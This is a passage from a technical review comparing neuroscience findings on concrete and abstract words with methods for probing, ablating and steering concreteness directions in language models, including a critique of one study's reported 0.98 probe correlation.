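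This adjustment could remove part of a real effect, since concreteness may be what makes the words easy. But a second experiment also suggests that the region is not specialised for concrete words. The researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the angular gyrus in 24 people and compared the results with those from pulses to a control site. Disruption slowed responses to concrete words by 78 milliseconds and to abstract words by 130.

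Evidence from brain damage also conflicts with the scans. Some patients with damage to the front of the temporal lobes, often from a form of dementia, understand abstract words better than concrete ones. This suggests that the area is important for concrete words, but Bucur and Papagno found no cluster for concrete words there. They suggest the conflict may arise because the patients are usually older than the volunteers in imaging studies and often do a different task, naming things.

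Murphy, Woolnough and colleagues (2026), in *Frontotemporal network interactions causally support rapid concreteness judgments during reading*, recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 19 people with epilepsy as they judged whether words referred to something they could directly perceive. The inferior frontal cortex responded more to concrete words, the opposite of the main finding from the meta-analyses. When the researchers electrically stimulated frontal sites in some of the patients, those patients' judgements became less accurate, especially for concrete words.

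The same study offers some evidence that concreteness is graded. The researchers trained decoders, which are much like probes, on brain responses to clearly concrete and clearly abstract words, then applied the decoders to words from the middle of the scale, such as "profit". In all ten patients whose decoders worked well enough, the outputs fitted an intermediate value better than the patient's own yes-or-no answers. However, a decoder that is unsure also tends to give intermediate outputs, so this test is biased towards the graded account.

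### Different kinds of abstract word

All these comparisons treat abstract words as one group. *In search of different categories of abstract concepts* (Conca, Catricalà and colleagues, 2021) divided them into emotions ("fear"), attitudes ("tolerance"), human actions ("punishment") and cognitions ("logic"). The study used fMRI adaptation, which relies on some neurons responding less when a stimulus repeats. If a region's response is weaker when "fear" follows another emotion word, the region probably encodes something the two words share.

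Thirty-six people read pairs of Italian nouns in the scanner. Pairs of emotion words and pairs of attitude words produced adaptation at the front of the left middle temporal gyrus, while pairs of concrete nouns produced it in the left fusiform gyrus. Words for cognitions and human actions produced it in neither region. The researchers suggest that these two categories may be too varied to depend on one area. They also cite research linking words for quantities, such as "immensity", to a parietal region that processes numbers.

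The study found no difference between concrete and abstract words in the brain regions that control how people retrieve and select meanings. Participants only had to read, so they needed little of this control. This result fits the suggestion that the frontal activity in other studies comes partly from the effort of making decisions about abstract words.

### What happens when people watch a film?

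People usually encounter words in a setting that helps them work out the meaning. In *When abstract becomes concrete, naturalistic encoding of concepts in the brain*, Kewenig, Vigliocco and Skipper (2024) analysed brain scans of 86 people who had each watched one of ten full-length films. They used the Brysbaert norms to select an average of 440 concrete and 440 abstract words from each film's dialogue. They controlled for factors including word frequency and the film's brightness and loudness as each word was spoken.

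Overall, concrete words produced more activity in areas for vision, hearing and movement, while abstract words produced more in areas that contribute to emotion, reward and social understanding, including the amygdala and parts of the prefrontal cortex. Several language areas responded to both, but at different times. Words that people associate with the mouth were linked to activity in these shared areas and not in the areas that responded more to abstract words, which counts against a special link between abstract concepts and the mouth. The study's contrast was fairly weak, since the abstract words averaged 1.83 on the five-point scale and the "concrete" words only 3.22, near the middle, where raters often disagree.

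The researchers then examined whether what was on screen changed the response. They used image-recognition software to list the objects visible in the two seconds before each word, and word vectors learned from text to measure how closely those objects were related to the word. "Love" would score high if people were kissing on screen, and "apple" would score low during a shot of the inside of a house.

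Context strongly affected the brain activity for both kinds of words. When abstract words came with related scenes, their pattern of brain activity correlated at 0.64 with the general pattern for concrete words and at 0.21 with the one for abstract words. When concrete words came with unrelated scenes, their pattern correlated at 0.49 with the general abstract pattern.

What changed is less clear. The brain may represent "love" more concretely during a kiss, or the viewer's visual areas may simply be responding to the kiss. The researchers checked whether related scenes contained more objects, which would give viewers more to look at. For abstract words, related scenes contained about 12% more objects, but the difference was not statistically significant. Counting objects, however, doesn't separate the response to a word from the response to the scene that gives the word its meaning.

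### Predictions for a language model

The simplest prediction is that a model has one graded axis for concreteness. The decoding results from Murphy and colleagues give this some support. The differences between emotions, cognitions and quantities suggest instead that a model might represent several properties, which people merge when they rate concreteness. A rough version of this would be:

concreteness ≈ a × sensory − b × emotional − c × social − d × linguistic

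Here "linguistic" means how much people learn the concept through language, and a, b, c and d are positive weights. Even if the model represents the four properties separately, a linear probe trained on the ratings could find their weighted sum.

Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by fitting a direction using only one kind of abstract word. For example, they could contrast tools with cognitions such as *logic*, then check where the emotion *fear* and the attitude *tolerance* fall along that direction. If it is a general concreteness axis, both words should fall towards the abstract end, roughly where people rate them. If they don't, the direction probably tracks something narrower. The brain results suggest that emotions and attitudes may behave alike in this test, and differently from cognitions.

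The film study suggests that a word's position should also change with its context. In a text model, *love* should look more concrete after a description of two people kissing than after a paragraph of moral philosophy. Such a shift would again be hard to interpret, because the hidden state for *love* also carries information about the words before it. A useful control would be a passage about equally concrete but irrelevant things, such as a lamp and a carpet. If *love* shifts just as far after that passage, the direction is probably picking up the concreteness of the preceding words.

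The theories also differ in how well they apply to a model trained only on text. Such a model has no imagery system of the kind Paivio described, but text does contain evidence of which words occur together, which ones carry emotion and how people use them in conversation. Three of the four theories therefore give reasons why a model could learn to separate concrete words from abstract ones from text alone, so finding a concreteness direction would not show that the model has anything like sensory experience.

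### Why brain data are a weak standard for models

Many of the brain findings concern where activity occurs. The fusiform gyrus probably responds to concrete words because it processes what people see, whereas a text-trained model receives no visual input and has no equivalent region. The model may represent the difference between concrete and abstract words accurately even if it doesn't divide them as the brain does. Any similarity to the brain's division may arise because people's writing reflects their experience of the world.

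Another difference is that the meta-analyses compare the overall amount of activity in a brain region, whereas a probe tests for information in the pattern across thousands of numbers. These two kinds of measurement can give different results in the brain as well. Chiou and colleagues cite evidence that patterns in the angular gyrus encode abstract meanings even though the region is less active for abstract words. Studies that compare a model's hidden states with patterns of brain activity avoid this particular problem.

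Brain data depend on the ratings too. Researchers generally use ratings of concreteness or imageability to decide which words count as concrete, so ambiguous words and disagreements among raters also affect the scan results. Bucur and Papagno note that many studies treat the two ratings as interchangeable, but in Kousta and colleagues' analysis of 4,274 words, imageability ratings had a single peak, unlike concreteness ratings. A brain response that rises smoothly with imageability could therefore be mistaken for evidence that concreteness is graded, and researchers could make the same mistake when they probe a language model.

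## How is a direction for abstraction found and tested?

Suppose a researcher has reliable concreteness ratings for several thousand nouns and wants to know whether a model represents concreteness along a direction. The researcher must choose contexts for the nouns and a token whose hidden state to record, fit a direction, and check it on new words. Finally, the researcher changes hidden states along the direction to see whether the output changes. The procedure for specificity or content independence is the same except for the labels.

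### Choosing the contexts and the token

Researchers can give the model each noun alone, in a fixed question, or in ordinary sentences. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared all three for 58 properties of words. They used a fixed question about the word's meaning, and for ordinary text they averaged the word's hidden states over 50 sentences. Context improved the results for every property, and averaging over sentences worked best. Averaging cancels much of what is particular to each sentence, but it also blends a word's senses, so it is a poor choice for studying figurative language.

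The choice of token can matter even more. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, compared four formatting tokens that come at the end of every prompt to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used each token's hidden states to find directions for hundreds of concepts, then tested whether adding these directions changed the model's answers as intended. For fears, such as a fear of marriage, this worked 75% of the time with one token and 9–12% of the time with the other three. For moods, the same token was the worst of the four, at 73%, and another reached 99%.

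They addressed this by choosing, at each layer, the token that draws most on the words that evoke the concept. This raised the average success rate to 78%, from 49% with the token that earlier work had used. A concreteness direction may therefore exist at one token even if a researcher finds none at another.

### Fitting a direction

A linear regression probe predicts a word's rating from its hidden state *h*:

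predicted rating = w · h + b

Here w · h is the weighted sum introduced earlier, and *b* is a constant. The usual way to choose the weights is to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the human rating of word *i*, ‖w‖ is the length of *w*, and λ sets the penalty for large weights. Researchers call this ridge regression. The penalty is necessary because Tikhomirova and Wulff, for example, trained each probe on at most 4,000 words, while some of their models have more than 5,000 numbers per hidden state. With more weights than words, an unpenalised probe could fit the training ratings perfectly, noise included.

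If the words are sorted into two groups instead of rated, logistic regression turns the same kind of weighted sum into the probability that a word belongs to one of the groups. Some researchers use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. An MLP can also detect properties that do not lie along a line, so its success does not show that there is a direction. Ghosh and Jiang used an MLP with three hidden layers for the probes that reached a correlation of 0.98, so that result is evidence that abstractness can be decoded, but not that it has a single direction.

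To find their direction, they used DiffMean, which is the average hidden state of one group minus the average of the other:

w = mean(h of concrete words) − mean(h of abstract words)

Dividing *w* by its length gives a direction *u* of length 1. With it, a researcher can do three things to a hidden state:

- **Project it onto the direction:** score = h · u
- **Remove the direction:** h′ = h − (h · u)u
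- **Steer along the direction:** h′ = h + αu

The number α sets how far to push the state. A positive α moves it towards the concrete end, and a negative α moves it towards the abstract end.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. DiffMean scored 0.942 and a linear probe 0.940. For steering, a language model judged whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and the benchmark combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 2. DiffMean scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098.

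Yao and colleagues distinguish measuring hidden states from displacing them, which helps explain why a probe and DiffMean can detect a concept equally well but steer differently. Training a probe finds the weights that best predict the label, including weights that cancel out irrelevant variation. DiffMean is the displacement from one group's average hidden state to the other's, which is closer to what steering requires. But this displacement includes every difference between the groups, even those unrelated to the concept.

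### When a direction mixes two properties

Suppose each of a model's hidden states has only two numbers, the first for concreteness and the second for word frequency relative to some baseline. Concreteness is 2 for every concrete word and 0 for every abstract word, while frequency varies within both groups. The concrete words average (2, 1) and the abstract words average (0, 0), so DiffMean is (2, 1).

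Now score two words along this direction. Dividing by its length would not change their order, so the example leaves that step out:

- a frequent abstract word at (0, 5) scores 0 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 5
- a rare concrete word at (2, 0) scores 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4

The direction ranks the abstract word as the more concrete of the two. Steering along it would also push the model towards common words, and a researcher who measured only concreteness would miss this effect.

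One fix is to match the groups on word frequency. If the researcher removes some of the more common concrete words until the rest average (2, 0), DiffMean becomes (2, 0). The abstract word then scores 0 and the concrete word 4.

Matching throws away data, so another option is to keep all the words and regress out frequency. The researcher fits

h = a + b × concreteness + c × frequency

In the example, *b* is (1, 0) and *c* is (0, 1). Subtracting *c* × frequency from every hidden state moves the frequent abstract word from (0, 5) to (0, 0) and the concrete average from (2, 1) to (2, 0), so DiffMean is again (2, 0). The regression has to include concreteness, because otherwise it would attribute part of the difference between the groups to frequency. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls a model that predicts hidden states from properties an encoding probe, the reverse of an ordinary probe. Such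 models are common in neuroscience.

An ordinary regression probe would find the right direction here without correction, because frequency doesn't improve its predictions once it uses the first number. In a real model, no single number represents concreteness this cleanly, and a probe will use any correlated property that improves its predictions.

### Which covariates matter?

A direction that seems to track concreteness may instead track another property of the words, such as their frequency, part of speech, emotional tone or the age at which people learn them. Using only nouns rules out part of speech, but the other properties have to be controlled by matching the words on them or by regression.

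A researcher can also train a predictor on the covariates alone and count only what the hidden states add. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) used this method when probing 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. The baseline was the best of several predictors that used only simple features, like the word's length and which letters it contains. At the end of a prompt that did not ask about the last letter, the probes seemed to find some information about it when compared with always guessing the most common letter, but none when compared with the stricter baseline.

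A simple baseline can be hard to beat. In *AxBench*, a classifier that only counted how often each word appeared in a text reached an AUROC of 0.914, not far below DiffMean's 0.942. A language model wrote many of the texts, and such texts tend to contain giveaway words.

But a study can control for too much. If Kousta and colleagues are right that emotional experience is part of abstract concepts, then regressing out emotional tone removes some of the property under study. Reporting results with and without the adjustment shows how much they depend on it.

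Sentence pairs that use the same noun literally and figuratively, like Ghosh and Jiang's, avoid many of these problems, but the words around the noun still differ. If "ladder" appears in one sentence about a roof and another about a career, a direction that separates the two could reflect office vocabulary, or figurative language in general. Since a language model wrote these pairs, a word-counting baseline would be useful too.

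### Has the probe memorised its words?

A noun's hidden states tend to be similar across sentences. If "carrot" appears in both the training and the test sentences, a probe can succeed by memorising the word's rating, without learning anything about concreteness. Researchers should therefore split the data by word, so that all the sentences for a given noun are in either the training set or the test set.

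The problem can be large even when most words are rare in the dataset. Ghosh and Jiang's 25,000 sentences contain 15,853 different nouns. Putting a random 80% of those sentences in the training set would still leave more than a third of the test sentences with a noun that also appears in training.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since the labels had nothing to do with language, a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

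They tested this on parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The MLP was 0.1 points better on the real task but could memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

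Critics have questioned what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters could solve them. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probes were applied to an untrained model instead of a trained one. This accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and how easily the word can be identified from the hidden states.

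With a split by word, memorised labels are no help on the test set, so the control serves a different purpose. Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffled the ratings among the words and subtracted the resulting R², the share of variation a probe explains, from the R² for the real ratings:

R²(selectivity) = R²(real ratings) − R²(shuffled ratings)

The shuffled R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. It was negative because the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Subtracting a negative shuffled R² from the real R² raises the result, so a real R² of 0.50 could become a selectivity of 1.08. That makes it important to report the real R² too, as the study did.

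None of these checks rules out a confound. A probe that detected only word frequency would still outperform a probe trained on random labels and work on new words, as long as frequency and concreteness were correlated in those words too.

### Can asking about concreteness create the signal?

Ghosh and Jiang prompt the model to rate a noun's concreteness from 1 to 5, then read the hidden state of the prompt's last token. This hidden state can reflect the whole sentence, but it also has to carry information about the number the model is about to output. The probe may therefore be reading a rating that the model computed because it was prompted for one.

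Acharya and colleagues designed a test for this problem. They gave each model a sentence containing no question, such as one stating that the word "cat" appears in it, and probed the hidden states at "cat". They compared these with the hidden states at the last token of a prompt that asked about the word's spelling. The hidden states at the word already contained its first and last letters. For the word's length, probes at the word did no better than the baseline, but probes after a question with three worked examples scored 38 percentage points above it.

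The question added more information in larger models than in smaller ones, but only in the later layers. Acharya and colleagues do not claim to know whether the extra information comes from new computation or from a change of format that makes existing information easier for a linear probe to read.

Even an unrelated question can move the measurement. In *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numerical ratings of their own states, every question shifted the probe readings, including questions about the length and formality of the text. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer one explanation. They treat a model as having a degree of belief in a concept *c*, such as a persona it might adopt. If *x* is the prompt, then

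log odds of c given x = log prior odds of c + log [p(x | c) / p(x | not c)]

Steering changes the first term and the prompt changes the second, so their effects add. In experiments with personas, this additive model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. If the same holds for concreteness, a question about it in the prompt is also a kind of intervention.

The wording of the prompt also affects the direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied DiffMean directions that are supposed to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël put the same tasks into 36 combinations of prompts and compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was 0.9995 between directions from the same prompts but different tasks, and 0.37 between directions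 from different prompts.

Choosing a different prompt could reverse a conclusion. With one combination, larger models seemed better at recognising tests (a correlation of 0.94 with size), and with another they seemed worse (−0.82). Across four models, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Using more prompts would help, but using more test items would make little difference. Noël also found that a direction built to carry no information about testing reproduced much of the published scores, because the test prompts differed from ordinary ones in superficial ways.

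Ghosh and Jiang chose the prompt that gave the highest correlation, about 0.98, with the noun at the end. The correlation fell to around 0.80 when the noun came earlier. A more cautious study would report results for several prompts and probe the noun's hidden state in a sentence that contains no question. If the probe works only after the question, the model can evidently compute how concrete a word is, but it may not represent this when it processes or generates ordinary text.

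### Removing the direction

Removing a direction, which researchers call ablation, tests whether the model uses it. The simplest method subtracts the projection onto DiffMean, but this can leave differences in concreteness between words. In the two-number example, it moves the frequent abstract word from (0, 5) to (−2, 4) and the rare concrete word from (2, 0) to (0.4, −0.8). The two groups now have the same average, but the difference in concreteness between these two words has grown from 2 to 2.4.

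LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes a smaller change. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average hidden state. Of all the linear edits that make these averages equal, LEACE uses the one that moves the hidden states least on average. It rescales the space so that every direction has equal variance, removes what correlates with the label, then reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary projection gives the same result if the data are already centred on zero and scaled in this way.

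In the example, with two groups of equal size, LEACE adds (1, 0.5) to every abstract word and subtracts it from every concrete one. The two words end up at (1, 5.5) and (1, −0.5), with the same concreteness. Their frequencies also change by half a point because the groups differed in average frequency, which a linear classifier could also have used to tell them apart. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE to preserve the hidden states' covariance with a second property, such as frequency in this example.

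*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that after this kind of erasure, a nonlinear probe may still recover the concept, and AUROC can stay above 0.5 even when the averages are equal. For example, suppose the concrete words score 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction while every abstract word scores 0. Both groups average 0, but a random concrete word scores higher than a random abstract one three times out of four, so the AUROC is 0.75.

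To conclude that a model uses a property, researchers also need to show that the damage comes from losing that property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, did this for parts of speech in BERT, an older language model. They compared LEACE and projection onto differences of means with an earlier method called INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the direction it finds. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly. Its accuracy with 45 fine-grained parts of speech was as follows:

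| Method | After removing part of speech | After removing as many random directions | After adding the correct labels back |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

INLP seemed to have the largest effect, but it required 765 projections, and removing that many random directions did even more damage. The other methods needed only 45. Removing 45 random directions barely affected BERT, while using these methods to remove part of speech hurt it considerably. Adding the correct labels back restored the accuracy, which suggests that the missing information caused most of the drop.

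Removing a random direction could be too weak a control for testing the concreteness direction. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space usually carries very little of the variation in the hidden states, so removing it should do almost nothing. Removing a direction that carries a lot of variation could do damage, whatever that direction represents. A more informative control would be a direction for another property, such as frequency, that carries about as much variation as the concreteness direction.

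### Steering along the direction

Steering needs a fair measure of how hard the push is. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the raw DiffMean direction was between 12% and 27% as long as the hidden state, depending on the size of the model. Adding the same multiple of DiffMean therefore pushed some models more than twice as hard as others. They instead set the push to a fixed fraction *c* of the hidden state's length:

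h′ = h + c‖h‖u

Ghosh and Jiang used α = ±40 for all four models, but by this standard the intervention may not have been equally strong in each.

Wu, Zhao and Chen found that the effect of steering rose with the strength *c* and then fell, because strong steering degraded the model's output. Researchers also have to choose the best layer and strength on one set of concepts and test them on another, since otherwise they may pick a combination that worked by chance. With these precautions, steering had a significant effect in models of every size Wu, Zhao and Chen tested, although it worked better for objects, people and cities than for abstractions.

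The controls also test whether the effect is specific to the concept. A direction for Paris should make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a direction for Tokyo should do the reverse, and random directions of equal length should do neither. An equivalent test for concreteness would push the model towards both the abstract and concrete ends of the scale and compare the results with random pushes. It would also need to measure fluency, word frequency and emotional tone, in case those change too.

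Researchers can partly predict whether steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model. Steering was more reliable when the two groups of examples were well separated along DiffMean, and when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. The study also compared seven types of prompt, which gave different directions that steered about equally well. So a direction can depend heavily on its prompt, as Noël found, and still steer the output as intended.

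Plain instructions worked better than steering in *AxBench*, where prompting scored 0.894 and DiffMean scored 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, which learn to break hidden states into many features without labels, scored 0.165. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply, chooses the steering strength separately for each feature and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to split a probe's direction into parts that drive the model's behaviour and parts that only let the probe read a property. A concreteness direction could be split in the same way, which would help to show whether the model uses concreteness itself or something that accompanies it.

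## At which layers can concreteness be read from a model?

Researchers could predict concreteness ratings before today's language models existed. In *Predicting Word Concreteness and Imagery*, Charbonnier and Wartena (2019) used fastText word vectors, which represent each word as one fixed list of numbers learned from the words that occur near it. Their predictions correlated with the Brysbaert norms at 0.905, or 0.911 when they added word endings and parts of speech. Those two features alone reached 0.604. In *Three Studies on Predicting Word Concreteness with Embedding Vectors*, Flor (2024) compared fourteen sets of vectors on the same norms and found correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. In 2024, Wartena applied the approach to BERT, whose hidden state for a word depends on the sentence. According to Ghosh and Jiang, those predictions also correlated very highly with human judgements.

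A fixed vector for each word is almost enough to separate clearly concrete words from clearly abstract ones. Charbonnier and Wartena also tested their method on 200 concrete and 200 abstract nouns that psychologists had picked because their ratings were far apart, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.990. A language model also looks up a fixed vector for each token before its first layer. A probe that separates *banana* from *justice* in an early layer may therefore be reading information that was already in that vector. The layers matter more when the distinction is finer, or when a word's concreteness depends on the sentence it appears in.

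### Concreteness among 58 properties of words

Tikhomirova and Wulff probed ten models for 58 properties of 9,966 words, about half of them nouns. The properties included concreteness (from the Brysbaert norms), frequency, pleasantness, and how quickly people recognise the word. Five models were encoders such as BERT, which let each token draw on the words on both sides of it. The other five were decoders, which generate text and let each token draw only on what came before. The decoders were more than 20 times as large as the encoders, so any difference between the two groups could come from size.

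For each layer, the researchers trained linear probes on some of the words and tested them on others. Each word contributed only one hidden state per layer, so no word appeared in both training and test, and a probe could not succeed by memorising words.

To compare properties, they calculated the average depth at which each could be read, giving more weight to the layers where the probe did better:

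centre of mass = Σ (depth × gain) / Σ gain

Depth is the layer's number divided by the number of layers. A layer's gain is its selectivity (the probe's R² minus its R² on shuffled ratings) minus the worst layer's selectivity. The centre of mass is the average depth, weighted by gain. In a model with four layers and gains of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, it would be (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.2) / 0.6, or about 0.54.

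Frequency and similar properties had their centre of mass in earlier layers, and concreteness, pleasantness and social meaning in later ones. This order was broadly similar across models. The correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.30, and it was above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. Leaving out frequency and the variety of a word's contexts, which are counted from text rather than collected from people, made little difference.

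When the words appeared in context, the probes kept 80–90% of their best selectivity through large parts of the network, so a later peak does not mean that early layers lack concreteness. When selectivity varies this little across layers, small differences determine which layer scores best, and two studies could easily name different layers despite having similar results. The pattern also varied by model. RoBERTa Large had high selectivity across a broad range of layers, whereas Qwen3-32B had a sharp peak in the middle.

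In decoders, the last layers were rarely the best for reading concreteness. The final fifth of layers contained less than 1% of the best layers, compared with 20% if they had been evenly spread. In encoders, the result depends on the scoring. The final fifth contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by ordinary R², so the evidence that late layers are worse is much stronger for decoders.

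### Why context changes the answer

The depth at which a property seems to peak also depends on whether the word appears in context. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that isolated words had later and sharper peaks than words in context, and that adding context raised R² by a median of 0.106. Flor's comparison also suggests that context helps. Two of the fourteen sets of vectors came from newer transformer models that received each word alone, and these correlated with the Brysbaert norms at 0.82 and 0.83. Vectors from word2vec, an older method that produces one fixed vector per word, did slightly better at 0.85.

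Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) examine the effect of context in more detail in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and into five others that mentioned the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. Subtracting a word's hidden state in the neutral prompt from its hidden state in another prompt gives the shift caused by the new context.

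The strongest axis captured only 7–15% of the variation in these shifts, so context did not push every word the same way. In all four models reported in detail, and at all three depths examined, more abstract words had larger angles between their shift and the average shift, with correlations between concreteness and angle from −0.21 to −0.41. Abstract words' shifts were harder to predict from those of other words, but they were not much larger than concrete words' shifts, and at three quarters of the network's depth they were slightly smaller.

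This may be one reason why averaging over 50 sentences worked best for Tikhomirova and Wulff. Averaging should help most with abstract words, since a single prompt shifts them less uniformly. If a study uses only one prompt, that prompt may be part of the reason it finds abstract words hard to place.

### Telling apart words that are close on the scale

A correlation over the whole scale can hide how well a probe does in different parts of it. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) therefore makes four separate comparisons, in several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. One compares extremely abstract words with extremely concrete ones. The other three compare neighbouring parts of the scale, at the abstract end, in the middle and at the concrete end. Each dataset is balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

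Linear probes separated the extremes of the scale with high accuracy in shallow layers, as expected from the results with fixed word vectors. Finer comparisons were harder. They were easiest in the middle of the scale, harder at the concrete end and hardest at the abstract end. Across the models, accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

The middle was easiest, which is surprising because raters disagree most there. But an average can still be useful when raters disagree. If 25 people rate a word with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average is only 0.3 points. Charbonnier and Wartena found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.13) between how much raters disagreed about a word and how badly their method predicted its average. Flor found that excluding disputed words improved predictions only for the remaining, undisputed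 words, so it was not useful in general.

Comparisons in the middle of the concreteness scale may be easier because models mostly distinguish two kinds of word, abstract and concrete. A comparison in the middle would then cross the boundary between the kinds, while a comparison at either end would stay within one kind. This fits Brysbaert and colleagues' suggestion that abstract and concrete words might be two kinds rather than two ends of a continuum. If a direction tracked concreteness evenly, comparisons between words equally far apart should be equally easy anywhere on the scale.

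Part of speech could also explain the result. Nouns have higher average ratings than verbs and adjectives, so in a mixed list a boundary near 3 would partly separate nouns from other words, and a probe could use that difference. The width of the bands could matter too. Thousands of words have ratings near the abstract end, and it is harder to tell a word rated 1.4 from one rated 1.8 than a word rated 2.5 from one rated 3.5. Deciding between these explanations would require testing only nouns, with the same distance between the bands in each comparison.

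Several things could explain why the abstract end is difficult. Raters agree less about abstract words than about concrete ones, so the labels are noisier. Hu and colleagues also found that context affects abstract words less uniformly, which would add to the problem. There may also be little to find, because "hope" and "equality" differ by only 0.22 points and it is not clear that people mean anything by the difference.

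### Asking the model about a noun in a sentence

Ghosh and Jiang studied four decoders: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 25,000 Wikipedia sentences, each containing a noun from the Brysbaert norms. They prompted each model to rate the noun's concreteness from 1 to 5 and applied an MLP probe to the hidden state of the prompt's last token. They did this with and without the sentence in the prompt, and also recorded the rating each model gave. The table shows the correlations with the human ratings.

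| Model | Probe, noun alone | Probe, noun in sentence | Model's own rating, noun alone | Model's own rating, noun in sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The probes predicted the human ratings much better than the models' own answers did. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of human ratings, while the models had to interpret the question unaided. Still, the result means that a hidden state can contain a lot of information about concreteness that doesn't appear in the model's answer.

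Some of the information about concreteness probably influences the model's ratings. Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, switched off the units that contributed most to predicting concreteness. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's fell from 0.47 to 0.19, compared with 0.42 after they switched off random units. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.74 to 0.66, but switching off random units lowered it to 0.70, so the evidence from that model is weak.

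When the prompt contained only the noun, Ghosh and Jiang's probes did about equally well at every layer. When the prompt included the sentence, the correlation with human ratings peaked in the early layers and then declined. Ghosh and Jiang conclude that early layers represent the concreteness of the word itself and that later layers adjust it to the sentence. The human ratings are for isolated words, so a model that correctly treated "window" as abstract in "window of opportunity" would match those ratings less closely.

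But the correlation rose again towards the end, slightly in Llama and most clearly in Gemma. In the final layer, it was 0.91 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen, 0.92 for Gemma and 0.86 for GPT-OSS, at least as high as the main results in the table. A simple explanation for this rise is that, near the end of the network, the last token's hidden state has to encode the rating the model is about to give, which is itself correlated with the human ratings. A steady adjustment to context does not explain the rise.

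### How much does the 0.98 show?

The correlation of 0.98 is far above the 0.91 that fixed word vectors reached and close to the limit set by noise in the ratings. Repeated nouns could have inflated it, since the 25,000 sentences contain only 15,853 different nouns. Ghosh and Jiang describe an 80–20 split in their main text and tenfold cross-validation in an appendix, but in neither place do they mention keeping all the sentences for one noun together.

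The problem would be especially serious for nouns presented without a sentence. Two rows for "carrot" would then have the same prompt, and therefore the same hidden state, as well as the same human rating. If one row were in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe could predict the test rating just by memorizing the training row. This would not apply if Ghosh and Jiang removed repeated nouns along with the sentences, but they do not mention doing so.

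The published numbers are enough to estimate how many rows could be affected. There are 25,000 − 15,853 = 9,147 more rows than nouns, and Ghosh and Jiang allowed no noun to occur more than 20 times. There are two extreme cases:

- If every repeated noun occurred 20 times, there would be about 9,147 / 19 = 481 repeated nouns. They would account for about 9,630 rows, or 39% of the total.
- If every repeated noun occurred twice, there would be 9,147 of them. They would account for 18,294 rows, or 73%.

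So between 39% and 73% of the rows share a noun with another row. Suppose the probe predicted a share *p* of the rows perfectly because it had seen the noun, and reached a correlation of 0.90 on the others. If both groups of nouns have equally varied ratings, the overall share of variation explained would be

R² = p + (1 − p) × 0.90²

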